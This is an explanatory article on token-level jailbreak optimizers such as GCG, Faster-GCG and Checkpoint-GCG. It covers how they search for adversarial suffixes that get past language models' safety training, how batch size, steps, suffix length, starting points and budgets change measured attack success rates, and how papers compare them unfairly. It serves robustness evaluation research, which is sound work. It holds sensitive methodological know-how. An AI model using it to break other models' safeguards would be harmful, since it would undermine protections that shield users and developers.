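# Hyperparameter tuning and fair comparison of token-level jailbreak optimizers

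## What token-level jailbreak optimizers are and what is being compared

A token-level jailbreak optimizer is an algorithm that searches for a short string of tokens that, when added to a prompt, makes a language model produce a chosen output. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, such as words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Most of these algorithms ignore readability, so the strings they find usually look like gibberish. Researchers run an optimizer against a model, count how often the attack works, and publish the count as evidence of how hard the model is to break or as evidence that the optimizer beats earlier ones.

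After a chat model has learned from web text, its developers train it further to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets past this safety training and draws out content the model would otherwise refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, and a second language model can write them too. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes both kinds from optimization-based jailbreaks, which an algorithm finds by improving a numerical score step by step.

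Most token-level optimizers assume white-box access, meaning the tester can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as each part of the input changes. Testers have this access when the weights are public or the model is their own. *HotFlip* (2017), an early paper on fooling classifiers that read text character by character, argues that complete knowledge of a model permits worst-case attacks, which can reveal much larger vulnerabilities than black-box attacks. Attack strings built on open models sometimes work on closed ones too. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested such strings on commercial systems. For about 87% of prompts on GPT-3.5 and 2% on Claude 2, at least one of several strings worked.

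### The loss and the success rate

The tester fixes everything in the model's input except one block of tokens, the suffix, which follows the user's request and which the optimizer may change. The tester also fixes a target, the sequence of tokens that the model should produce. The optimizer then tries to minimize the token-forcing loss, which is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the target:

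$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\left(t_i \mid C(\mathbf{x}),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the suffix, $C(\mathbf{x})$ is the full input with the suffix in place, and $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the target tokens. Suppose the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 in turn. The whole target then has probability 0.0625 and the loss is 2.77. If all three probabilities rise to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.32. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to produce the target.

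The usual target for a jailbreak is an affirmative opening that restates the request. Zou and colleagues preferred this to a complete harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers, and fixing one would rule out others that the model is more likely to give. This choice assumes that a model that has begun to comply will continue. However, *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes outputs that start with the target opening and then turn into a refusal or something harmless, so a low loss is only a proxy for a jailbreak.

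Hence the second measure, the attack success rate (ASR). For $N$ test prompts it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if a judge counts the attack on prompt $j$ as a success and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a classifier, a language model, a person or a plain rule. Zou and colleagues used two standards. In one test the model had to output an exact given string; in another, any reasonable attempt at the request counted, and deciding that sometimes took a human reader. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an attack succeeded whenever the output contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. The choice matters a good deal. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored attacks on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, both ways: the refusal-phrase rule gave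 93.3%, and GPT-4o acting as judge gave 62.6%.

### One step of GCG

Zou and colleagues introduced the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) algorithm in 2023, and most later methods modify it or are compared with it. GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and repeats the following loop.

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current suffix. The backward pass yields a gradient for each suffix position: one number for every token in the vocabulary, estimating how the loss would change if that token stood there.
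2. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the most negative numbers.
3. Build a batch of *B* candidates. Each candidate is a copy of the current suffix with one token replaced; the algorithm draws the position at random, and then the replacement at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model forward on every candidate to get its exact loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix, and start again.

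Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256, a batch of 512 and 500 steps. That is 256,000 candidate evaluations per attack (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Faster-GCG*). The published algorithm replaces the current suffix with the best candidate in the batch without comparing the two, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

GCG uses a shortlist because there are too many possible swaps to test at every step. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to swap a single token, and testing each of them once would take more evaluations than the entire 500-step run. GCG instead tests 512 swaps per step, fewer than one in a thousand, and uses the gradient to focus on promising ones.

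### Why the gradient is only a guide

A gradient describes what happens when an input changes by a tiny amount, but tokens can't change that way. The model represents each token as a vector, called its embedding, and swapping tokens means jumping from one vector to another with no valid token in between. The model normally looks up an embedding by its row number in a table, an operation that has no derivative. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), which adapts these searches to find inputs that activate a model's internal features, explains that multiplying the table by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives the same result as the lookup and does have a derivative.

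What comes out is a linear estimate. Li and colleagues write the loss after putting token $i$ at position $t$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}^{(t \to i)}) = \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{g}_t^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{v}_t) + \text{error}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the embedding of the current token, $\mathbf{w}_i$ that of the replacement, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ the gradient. GCG ranks tokens by the middle term and ignores the error. The error is negligible when the two embeddings lie close together and may be large when they don't. Xu and colleagues add a geometric complaint. The middle term grows with the length of the jump as well as with how well the jump lines up with the downhill direction, so a distant, poorly aligned token can outrank a nearer one that points the right way. Long jumps are also where the linear estimate is least reliable.

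Over 640 samples, Li and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of the shortlisted tokens with their ranking by actual change in loss. The concordance coefficient, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, was 0.044. Penalizing distant tokens raised it to 0.285. The first figure measures only the ordering within the shortlist, after the gradient has been used to discard nearly all of the vocabulary, so the gradient could still be much better than chance at choosing the top 256 tokens.

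GCG can work with a rough gradient because it scores the candidate swaps by their exact loss before choosing one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this when it replaces the backward pass with a learned prediction of the gradient and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged, since the exact loss still determines which candidate is chosen. The gradient affects which swaps are tested, and a larger batch gives the search more chances to make up for a bad ranking. This is one reason the search settings matter so much to the attack's measured strength.

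### Three families of search

GCG is a discrete coordinate search method. Such methods keep a suffix of actual tokens throughout the search and improve it by changing one or a few positions at a time. GCG's descendants mostly change some part of this loop. Jia and colleagues merge several good single-token swaps into one larger change. Li and colleagues favour the better-ranked tokens on the shortlist instead of sampling uniformly. They also record which suffixes have been tried, because they found that about 6% of GCG's evaluations were repeats. Tan and colleagues sometimes accept a slightly worse candidate to escape local optima.

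Continuous relaxation drops the requirement that the suffix consist of real tokens during the search. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced one such method, GBDA, which gives each position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and feeds the model a blend of embeddings weighted by that distribution. The Gumbel-softmax makes sampling from these distributions differentiable, and lowering its temperature brings the samples closer to single tokens. Gradient descent can then adjust every position at once, without scoring a batch of candidates. The difficulty is converting the blend back into tokens at the end, because a blend with a low loss may not be near any real suffix with a low loss. Jia and colleagues remark that large language models amplify this gap.

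Gradient-free search uses only forward passes. BEAST (2024) keeps a set of partial strings, extends each with tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, scores the results and keeps the best. Cardoso and colleagues consider speed its main advantage. An even simpler method changes the suffix at random and keeps the change if the loss falls. These methods need some score from the model but no access to its weights.

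These categories are not sharply separated. For example, *Claudini* (2026), a paper in which AI coding agents designed new attack algorithms, lists BEAST with the gradient-free methods in its text but with the discrete ones in its table of baselines.

### From universal triggers to more than thirty methods

Gradient-guided token swapping predates chat models and was not first used for jailbreaks. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used the swap estimate from *HotFlip* to find short token sequences that cause a model to make errors on any input from a dataset. For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, these triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the examples where it did follow. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to find prompts that bring out what fill-in-the-blank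 language models have learned. Its loop had the same basic steps later used by GCG. It estimated the effect of swaps, shortlisted candidates, scored the shortlist with forward passes and kept the best.

Automatic search did badly against chat models at first, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier papers that reported failing to produce reliable attacks this way. The one difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is that GCG spreads its batch of replacements over all positions, while AutoPrompt picks a single position and tests replacements there. The table gives success rates on Zou and colleagues' exact-string test, each followed by the average loss on the target.

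| Method | Family | Vicuna-7B: ASR (loss) | Llama-2-7B-Chat: ASR (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | continuous relaxation | 0% (2.9) | 0% (5.0) |
| PEZ | continuous relaxation | 0% (2.3) | 0% (4.5) |
| AutoPrompt | discrete coordinate search | 25% (0.5) | 3% (0.9) |
| GCG | discrete coordinate search | 88% (0.1) | 57% (0.3) |

AutoPrompt and GCG can be compared directly because both ran with the same batch size, shortlist and number of steps. The results for GBDA and PEZ (a 2023 method) are harder to interpret. Both also ran for 500 steps, but on 16 sequences in parallel, which apparently amounts to about 8,000 forward and backward passes, compared with GCG's 256,000 forward passes. Their scores of zero may be due to the methods, the smaller amount of computation, or both.

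The field grew quickly after GCG. *Claudini* lists 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026, 17 of them in 2024 alone. It classifies 21 as discrete, eight as continuous relaxations and four as gradient-free. Papers now use some method names inconsistently. *TAO-Attack* uses "I-GCG" for Jia and colleagues' method, but *Claudini* calls that method "MC-GCG" and uses "I-GCG" for an unrelated 2024 method that rescales gradients.

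Published methods often include more than a search algorithm. *Claudini* marks nine of the 33 as containing parts specific to jailbreaking, such as loss terms that push the model away from refusals. Jia and colleagues changed the target text and the starting suffix as well as the search. In their timing experiment, switching from single-token to multi-token updates raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54% to 72%. The complete method reached nearly 100%, so a fair share of its lead over GCG came from changes other than the new way of swapping tokens.

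### Two questions behind one number

An attack success rate can be evidence of which algorithm searches better or of how robust a model is, but these two questions call for different experiments. To compare algorithms, a tester varies the algorithm and holds fixed the model, the targets, the judge and the attack budget, which is the computation, queries or time that an attack may use on one prompt. To assess a model, the tester looks for the strongest attack that the budget allows, whichever algorithm produces it.

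The Llama-2 column of the table shows how much a model's apparent vulnerability depends on the optimizer. A tester using only PEZ would have found that the model never produced the target string, but with GCG the same model produced it for 57% of targets. If the judge is right, a success proves that a working suffix exists, whereas a failure shows only that this search, with these settings, did not find one. Measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on how vulnerable the model is to suffixes of that length.

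Tan and colleagues do not separate a model's robustness from the difficulty of finding a working suffix. GPT-4o judged their attacks successful on 62.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, and they conclude that larger models are more robust. They also suggest that larger models have more complex loss landscapes, in which good suffixes are harder to find. But if such suffixes exist, a better algorithm or a longer run might find them. To save compute, Tan and colleagues used a batch of 100 and 200 steps, or about 20,000 evaluations, compared with 256,000 in the original GCG setting. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the 4.0% reflects a robust model or a short search. The three models also come from different developers, so size isn't the only difference between them.

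If unsuitable settings or faulty code make GCG's measured success rate too low, a new algorithm's lead over GCG looks larger than it is, and a defended model looks safer than it is. An over-lenient judge inflates success rates, which makes models look more vulnerable than they are and can hide real differences between algorithms by pushing all their rates towards 100%. Easy tasks can hide differences in the same way. On Vicuna-7B, GCG led AutoPrompt by 63 percentage points when the model had to produce an exact string, but by four (99% against 95%) when any reasonable attempt to comply with a harmful request counted as success.

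Some errors cancel when comparing algorithms. For example, a bug in shared code that weakens every method equally may leave their ranking unchanged. The same bug can still distort a robustness claim, which depends on the success rate itself and not just on the ranking. Comparing two models under one fixed attack doesn't solve this, since settings that work well on one model may work badly on the other. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* applied Zou and colleagues' default GCG settings to different models. This is common practice, but it leaves unclear how much of any low success rate is due to the model rather than the settings.

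## The search settings and how each changes the result

Before running GCG, a tester must choose the number of candidates per step, the size of the token shortlist, the number of steps, and the suffix's length and starting tokens. Later methods add further settings, such as a sampling temperature or a momentum term. All of these settings affect how many suffixes the search tries and which ones, but not what counts as a success.

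### Candidates per step

Suppose that a fraction *q* of the swaps on the shortlists would lower the loss. The chance that a random batch of *B* candidates contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^B$$

If one swap in a hundred helps, a batch of 64 contains a helpful one 47% of the time and a batch of 512 contains one 99% of the time. Later in the search, when perhaps one swap in a thousand helps, those chances fall to 6% and 40%. GCG adopts the best candidate even when every candidate is worse than the current suffix, so a small batch can undo earlier progress. In a very large batch, each extra candidate requires another forward pass but adds less than the one before, and always taking the steepest available drop may lead the search into a local optimum sooner.

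Li and colleagues ran GCG and their own Faster-GCG on the 2023 chat model Llama-2-7B, with 64 and with 512 candidates, using 100 harmful requests. They report an average grade as the attack success rate (ASR). For each request, they try the ten lowest-loss suffixes, two language-model judges grade each answer from 0 to 1, and the best grade counts.

| Method | Candidates | Final loss | Mean grade | Time |
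|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 64 | 0.350 | 58.2% | 7 min |
| GCG | 512 | 0.247 | 65.5% | 49 min |
| Faster-GCG | 64 | 0.268 | 66.0% | 7 min |
| Faster-GCG | 512 | 0.244 | 67.2% | 49 min |

Increasing the number of candidates from 64 to 512 raised GCG's grade by 7.3 points and Faster-GCG's by 1.2, which cut Faster-GCG's lead from 7.8 points to 1.7. This is good evidence that Faster-GCG makes better use of a small batch, as its designers intended. But a reader who saw only the results for 64 candidates would find a lead more than four times as large as the one at 512, GCG's original batch size.

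Li and colleagues set the shortlist to half the candidate count, which gives 32 tokens for a batch of 64. If they kept this rule for the larger batch, the shortlist grew to 256 tokens, and the table shows the combined effect of batch size and shortlist size.

### Size of the token shortlist

The shortlist size *k* controls how heavily the search relies on the gradient. With 20 suffix positions and a shortlist of 256, there are 5,120 possible swaps, and a batch of 512 covers about a tenth of them. A shortlist of one would leave only 20 possible swaps, so most of the batch would be duplicates, and the search would never try a token that the gradient ranked second. If the shortlist held the entire vocabulary, the gradient would have no influence and GCG would become a random search over single-token swaps.

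The best shortlist size depends on how well the gradient ranks tokens. Li and colleagues found near-zero concordance within the shortlist, which seems to favour a long list, since a low-ranked token would be about as likely to help as a high-ranked one. However, they measured this on a one-token suffix with a shortlist of 64, so it may not hold for tokens ranked around 200th in a suffix of normal length. They set the shortlist size to half the number of candidates in a batch. For a 20-token suffix, this samples a tenth of the shortlisted swaps at any batch size, and smaller batches draw only from the tokens that the gradient ranks highest.

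### Number of steps

GCG changes one token per step, so it needs at least 20 steps to replace every token in a 20-token suffix. In practice it needs many more, because the best token for one position depends on the tokens in the others.

Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) ran GCG with different step limits as part of JailTrickBench, their benchmark of jailbreak settings in *Bag of Tricks*. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and scored the outputs with both a list of refusal phrases and GPT-4 as judge.

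| Steps | 150 | 300 | 450 | 600 | 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, refusal phrases | 6% | 10% | 26% | 36% | 38% |
| ASR, GPT-4 | 4% | 8% | 18% | 30% | 26% |

The success rate was still rising steeply around 500 steps, the usual stopping point. It leveled off after 600 steps, and the apparent drop from 30% to 26% under GPT-4 is a difference of only two requests.

More steps don't always help. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, attacked a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by SecAlign, a defense that trains a model to ignore instructions planted in the documents it processes. GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 prompts within 500 steps. Running it longer, in some cases for thousands of steps, helped only marginally. To avoid wasting computation on stuck searches, their own method moves on when the best loss has changed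 by no more than 0.00001 over 250 steps.

A step limit that is high enough for one model can be too low for another. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) ran GCG for at most 250 steps. The average attack took 1,097 seconds on Llama-2-7B but only 74 seconds on Vicuna-7B, a model of similar size. GCG succeeded on 58% of prompts for Llama-2 and 98% for Vicuna, so the time difference is probably due to successful runs stopping early. If so, the limit would have made little difference on Vicuna but ended many searches on Llama-2 before they found a successful attack.

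Early stopping can also end a search with a false success. The original GCG code checks outputs against a list of refusal phrases and stops when it finds none, so a refusal worded differently also ends the search. Xu and colleagues used a longer list to reduce this problem.

### Suffix length

A longer suffix gives the optimizer more ways to influence the output but makes the search harder. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each added position multiplies the number of possible suffixes by 32,000. A batch of 512 candidates tests about 26 swaps per position in a 20-token suffix but about five in a 100-token suffix. Forward passes also take longer.

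JailTrickBench tested suffix lengths from 10 to 100 tokens. Under the refusal-phrase rule, success rose from 6% at 10 tokens to 30% at 60, jumped to 88% at 70 and then levelled off at about 92%. With GPT-4 as the judge, success was 18% at 60 tokens, 60% at 70 and between 54% and 70% for longer suffixes. It is plausible that longer suffixes succeed more often, but a jump of 58 points from ten extra tokens is odd, and the plot doesn't name the target model. The results also fit poorly with the benchmark's test of step limits. The length test gives 2% at 20 tokens, whereas the step test gives 26% at 450 steps and 36% at 600. If the length test used GCG's usual step count and the step test used its usual suffix length, the model or some other setting must have differed.

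The effect was much smaller when Mu and colleagues went from 20 to 30 tokens. Success rose from 58% to 64% on Llama-2-7B, from 74% to 80% on Llama-2-13B and from 98% to 100% on Vicuna-7B. With 50 prompts, these gains are three, three and one extra successes. The 30-token result for Llama-2-13B is well within the 95% confidence interval for 20 tokens, which runs from 61.8% to 86.2%. The attacks also took 17% longer on Llama-2-7B and 20% longer on Llama-2-13B. *Mask-GCG*, a method that finds and removes suffix tokens that contribute little, removed an average of 7.5% of a 30-token suffix and 4.1% of a 20-token one, so most positions seem to matter even in the longer suffixes.

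Suffix length and placement can together matter more than the search algorithm. Li and colleagues also tested Faster-GCG++, a variant that doubles the suffix to 40 tokens and lets it go before the request instead of after it. Averaged over five models, Faster-GCG scored 3.7 points higher than GCG, and these two changes, which they call minor, added another 8.6. On Qwen3-4B the score rose from 54.2% to 77.6%. Because length and placement changed together, the results can't show how much each contributed.

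All of these tests built a separate suffix for each prompt. When one suffix has to work on many prompts, extra length can make it less effective. Yang and colleagues optimized universal suffixes on ten training prompts, then tested them on 198 others, trying to make the SecAlign-defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct obey a planted instruction.

| Suffix length | ASR on 10 training prompts | ASR on 198 held-out prompts |
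|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 100% | 75.3% |
| 25 tokens | 100% | 64.1% |
| 30 tokens | 100% | 45.5% |

The results suggest that the longer suffixes overfit, exploiting features of the ten training prompts that other prompts lack. A tester who looked only at the training prompts would see no difference between the three lengths. However, each row appears to describe a single suffix. The 198 prompts are enough to estimate how well that suffix generalizes, but another search at the same length might have found a better or worse one.

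### Starting suffix and restarts

The starting suffix affects which local optimum the search reaches. It is usually a row of exclamation marks, but this isn't always equivalent across models because each model divides text into tokens differently. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard row didn't divide into tokens properly, so Li and colleagues had to use a different 20-token start.

Yang and colleagues compared several starts on the SecAlign-defended model, using the same 50 prompts.

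| Starting suffix | ASR |
|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | 6% |
| Random tokens, with restarts | 6% |
| The target phrase, repeated | 6% |
| A suffix that had worked on another prompt | 16% |
| A suffix carried over from earlier versions of the model | 88% |

The last row is the paper's own method, Checkpoint-GCG, which uses the intermediate versions, called checkpoints, saved while a developer trains a model to resist attacks. It first attacks the undefended model, where success is easy, then uses the resulting suffix to start the attack on the next checkpoint, and so on until it reaches the finished model. An outside attacker usually lacks these checkpoints. The method also often uses more than 500 steps, but giving ordinary GCG the same number barely helped, so most of the gain must come from better starting points. Working suffixes existed for at least 88% of the prompts, and GCG from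 its usual start missed nearly all of them.

Finding a good starting suffix also takes computation, and counting only the steps after the start leaves that computation out. Jia and colleagues' method begins from a suffix that has already worked elsewhere. When Li and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B, the loss was 0.567 before the first step, while GCG with 64 candidates took 500 steps to reach 0.350. The advantage may not carry over to other models. Jia and colleagues' method scored 31.4 points above GCG on Llama-2-7B, for which Li and colleagues had the suffixes released by the method's designers, but 8.4 points below GCG on Llama-3.1-8B and 19.7 below on Qwen3.5-4B. The method also changes the target text, so the starting suffix may not be the only reason for these differences.

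A restart abandons a stuck search and tries again from a new random suffix. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* runs succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With a fixed total number of steps, however, more restarts mean shorter runs and a smaller *p*. In the JailTrickBench step test, under the refusal-phrase rule, 10% of attacks succeeded with 300 steps and 36% with 600. Two independent 300-step runs would succeed on at most 19% of requests, so a single 600-step run was the better choice in that test.

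Yang and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether random restarts help. Their runs restarted only after 250 steps without improvement and were limited to 500 steps in total, so each attack could restart at most once. A fairer test would allow many more steps or restart stuck runs sooner.

### Sampling temperature and distance penalty

A setting called the sampling temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly Faster-GCG favours the higher-ranked tokens on a shortlist. The token ranked *r* on a shortlist of length *K* has probability

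$$P_\tau(r)=\frac{(K+1-r)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(K+1-j)^{1/\tau}}$$

A very high temperature makes sampling uniform, as in GCG. At a temperature of zero, the optimizer always takes the top-ranked tokens. With a shortlist of 32 and a temperature of 0.1, the top token has a 29% chance of selection, compared with 3% under uniform sampling, and about 96% of draws come from the top eight. A low temperature saves evaluations if the ranking is good but wastes them on the wrong tokens if it isn't.

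Faster-GCG adds a distance penalty with weight $\lambda$ to improve the ranking of tokens. When $\lambda$ is zero, the ranking uses the gradient alone. When $\lambda$ is very high, the ranking is mostly by distance, so the search picks tokens close to the current one whether or not they are likely to lower the loss.

Li and colleagues varied each setting while holding the other fixed, again on Llama-2-7B with 100 requests and 64 candidates.

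| Distance weight | Temperature | Final loss | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.292 | 64.2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.268 | 66.0% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.289 | 63.6% |
| 10 | uniform sampling | 0.309 | 63.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.347 | 59.2% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.317 | 60.2% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.307 | 58.8% |

Changing the distance weight moves the grade by 7.2 points, while changing the temperature moves it by 2.4. Li and colleagues write that every positive weight improves on zero, which is true of the loss, but a weight of 30 gives a slightly lower grade than no penalty. A weight of 30 also gives a lower loss than a weight of 3 but a worse grade, so a tester who tuned for loss could choose a different weight from one who tuned for the judges' grades.

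Some of these differences may be noise. Li and colleagues ran Faster-GCG++ three times on ten requests, and the average loss had a standard deviation of 0.020. From this they infer a standard deviation of about 0.006 for 100 requests. If the same holds for Faster-GCG, its lowest loss of 0.268 is probably better than the neighbouring 0.289. They give no such estimate for the grades, so a gap of one or two points is hard to interpret.

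Settings lists can be confusing because "temperature" can also mean how randomly the target model picks its words, or the Gumbel-softmax temperature in GBDA. In GBDA, a high value allows blends that resemble no real token, and a very low one makes the gradients unreliable.

### Momentum and learning rate

Momentum lets earlier gradients influence the current shortlist. Instead of using the latest gradient $\mathbf{g}_t$ alone, the optimizer uses a running sum:

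$$\mathbf{m}_t=\mu\,\mathbf{m}_{t-1}+\mathbf{g}_t$$

Setting $\mu$ to zero gives ordinary GCG. A moderate value can smooth erratic changes between steps. If $\mu$ is close to 1, the shortlist depends mostly on gradients from suffixes that the search has already replaced. This is a bigger risk with tokens than with small continuous changes, because a single token swap can change the gradient at every other position. Mu and colleagues list Zhang and Wei's momentum variant of GCG among the attempts to make the search more efficient.

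GCG has no learning rate because it swaps whole tokens. Continuous methods need one to set how far they move embeddings or token probabilities along the gradient at each step. If the learning rate is too low, the search ends near where it began, and a method that rounds to the nearest real token may never change a token. If it is too high, each step overshoots and the loss jumps around without settling. Testers should choose the rate by the loss measured after the suffix is converted to real tokens, not before.

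### Why testing one setting at a time can mislead

The effect of one setting often depends on the others. A longer suffix needs more candidates to cover each position equally well, and a better starting suffix reduces the steps needed. Li and colleagues found a more striking example when they switched off Faster-GCG's distance penalty, lower temperature and record of tried suffixes.

| Distance penalty | Lower temperature | Record of tried suffixes | Final loss | Mean grade |
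|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.350 | 58.2% |
| yes | no | yes | 0.309 | 63.9% |
| no | yes | yes | 0.347 | 59.2% |
| yes | yes | no | 0.563 | 42.2% |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.268 | 66.0% |

Without the record, the other two changes together make the attack much worse than GCG. Someone studying ordinary GCG would not predict this, because GCG repeats so few evaluations that the record would seem only a small convenience. A tester who tried the other two changes before thinking of the record would probably have dropped both.

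Li and colleagues don't explain the collapse, but repetition is a likely cause. With 64 candidates and 20 positions, each position gets about three draws per step, nearly all from its top eight tokens. If the rankings change little after a swap, the next batch will contain many of the same suffixes. Because GCG always adopts the best candidate, the search could then alternate between a few suffixes, which the record prevents.

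In the published pseudocode, the optimizer builds the shortlist from the gradient alone, then reorders it using the distance penalty. Under uniform sampling the order makes no difference, so the penalty should have no effect in the second row. Either the code applies the penalty earlier than the pseudocode does, or the improvement over GCG comes from the record alone. A run with only the record switched on would distinguish between these two explanations.

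One-at-a-time testing is popular because it needs few runs. For nine settings with five values each, it takes 37 configurations, while testing every combination would take almost two million. Methods that vary all the settings together can sample from those combinations without running them all. Li and colleagues' sensitivity study covers seven of the 16 possible pairs of distance weight and temperature. Their chosen pair beats its neighbours when either setting is changed alone, but a better pair could differ in both, for example with a higher weight and a higher temperature.

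### How "GCG" differs between papers

"GCG" can refer to attacks with different settings, though papers often report its results as if it were one fixed attack. The table compares the original setting with four later ones. The number of evaluations is the number of candidates per step multiplied by the number of steps, though runs that succeed early may use fewer.

| Work | Candidates | Steps | Evaluations | Context |
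|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (2023) | 512 | 500 | 256,000 | original setting |
| Xu and colleagues (JailTrickBench, 2024) | 64 | 500 | 32,000 | smaller batch to avoid running out of memory |
| Tan and colleagues (2025) | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | shorter search to save compute |
| Mu and colleagues (2025) | 512 | 250 | 128,000 | same limits for GCG and *Mask-GCG* |
| Li and colleagues (2026 version) | 64 | 500 | 32,000 | same limits for all GCG variants |

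The largest search has almost 13 times as many evaluations as the smallest. Li and colleagues also used a shortlist of 32 tokens, while Mu and colleagues and JailTrickBench kept the original 256. Even one paper can use the name "standard GCG" for different searches. Yang and colleagues report it both with a limit of 500 steps and with as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used on the same prompt. For universal suffixes, they allow 500 steps per training prompt, or 5,000 in total.

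Li and colleagues wanted to know which method does best with few evaluations, so a small batch makes sense. Limited memory is a weaker reason to use fewer candidates, because a tester can score 512 candidates in eight groups of 64 and pick the best overall. This gives the same search as one large batch but takes longer.

Matching the number of candidates and steps doesn't guarantee the same attack. JailTrickBench and Li and colleagues both ran GCG on Llama-2-7B with 64 candidates, 500 steps, a 20-token suffix and requests from AdvBench. JailTrickBench found a success rate of 8% when judged by refusal phrases and 2% when judged by GPT-4, while Li and colleagues reported 49.7%. The two studies used different shortlists, sets of requests and scoring methods, and Li and colleagues tried ten suffixes per request.

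Another possible cause is the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. Li and colleagues left it empty. In JailTrickBench, adding a safety-focused system prompt cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts, from 28% to 0% on the same model. If JailTrickBench's GCG runs also included such a prompt, that could explain much of the gap.

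## Giving competing attacks the same budget

Papers often compare attacks by giving each the same number of steps, but the computation per step varies widely between methods. In Zou and colleagues' comparison of GCG with GBDA, for example, both ran for 500 steps. A backward pass needs about twice the computation of a forward pass, so a GCG step with its 512 candidates required about eleven times as much computation as a GBDA step on 16 sequences.

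*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) estimates how many floating-point operations (FLOPs) each of five attacks uses per step on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | What it does | FLOPs per step |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | a second language model rewrites the prompt | 9.7 × 10¹³ |
| BEAST | extends partial strings with likely tokens | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| GCG | swaps one suffix token | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
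| REINFORCE-GCG | GCG with a judge's feedback in its objective | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| AutoDAN | evolves readable prompts | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

GCG and REINFORCE-GCG both usually run for 500 steps, but REINFORCE-GCG uses about four times as much computation over those steps. The extra computation could account for some or all of any lead it shows.

### What FLOPs, queries and time leave out

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks, records three kinds of resource use for every run. Which one matters most depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what attackers can see and do and what resources they have.

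| Measure | What it counts | What it hides | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | arithmetic done by all the models involved | memory limits, idle hardware, human effort | comparing algorithms on models with public weights |
| Queries | calls to the target model | the size of each call, and work done on other models | attacks on a closed model through its provider |
| Wall time | hours from start to finish | differences in hardware and code quality | a tester with a fixed machine and a deadline |

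FLOPs are the best default for comparing search algorithms because they don't depend on the graphics card or on how well the code is optimized. But two attacks with equal FLOPs can take very different amounts of time. For example, generating an answer one token at a time leaves much of the hardware idle unless the tester generates many answers together.

FLOP counts also exclude work that people did beforehand. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) reports total FLOPs alongside success rates for five attacks on ten models. The PRS attack succeeded on 89% of requests on average, against 28% for GCG, and also did best on FLOPs. PRS improves a suffix by random changes, but it also places the request inside a ready-made template, and the FLOP count leaves out the effort of writing that template. The comparison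 is therefore good evidence that PRS is effective and needs little compute, but much weaker evidence that random search beats gradient-guided search.

Papers define "query" differently. *AdversariaLLM* counts every forward pass as a query. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts each round of an attack, in which the target model gives one answer, as one query. Its GCG attack runs for ten rounds and tests 128 candidates per round, so it makes more than 1,280 queries by the first definition and ten by the second.

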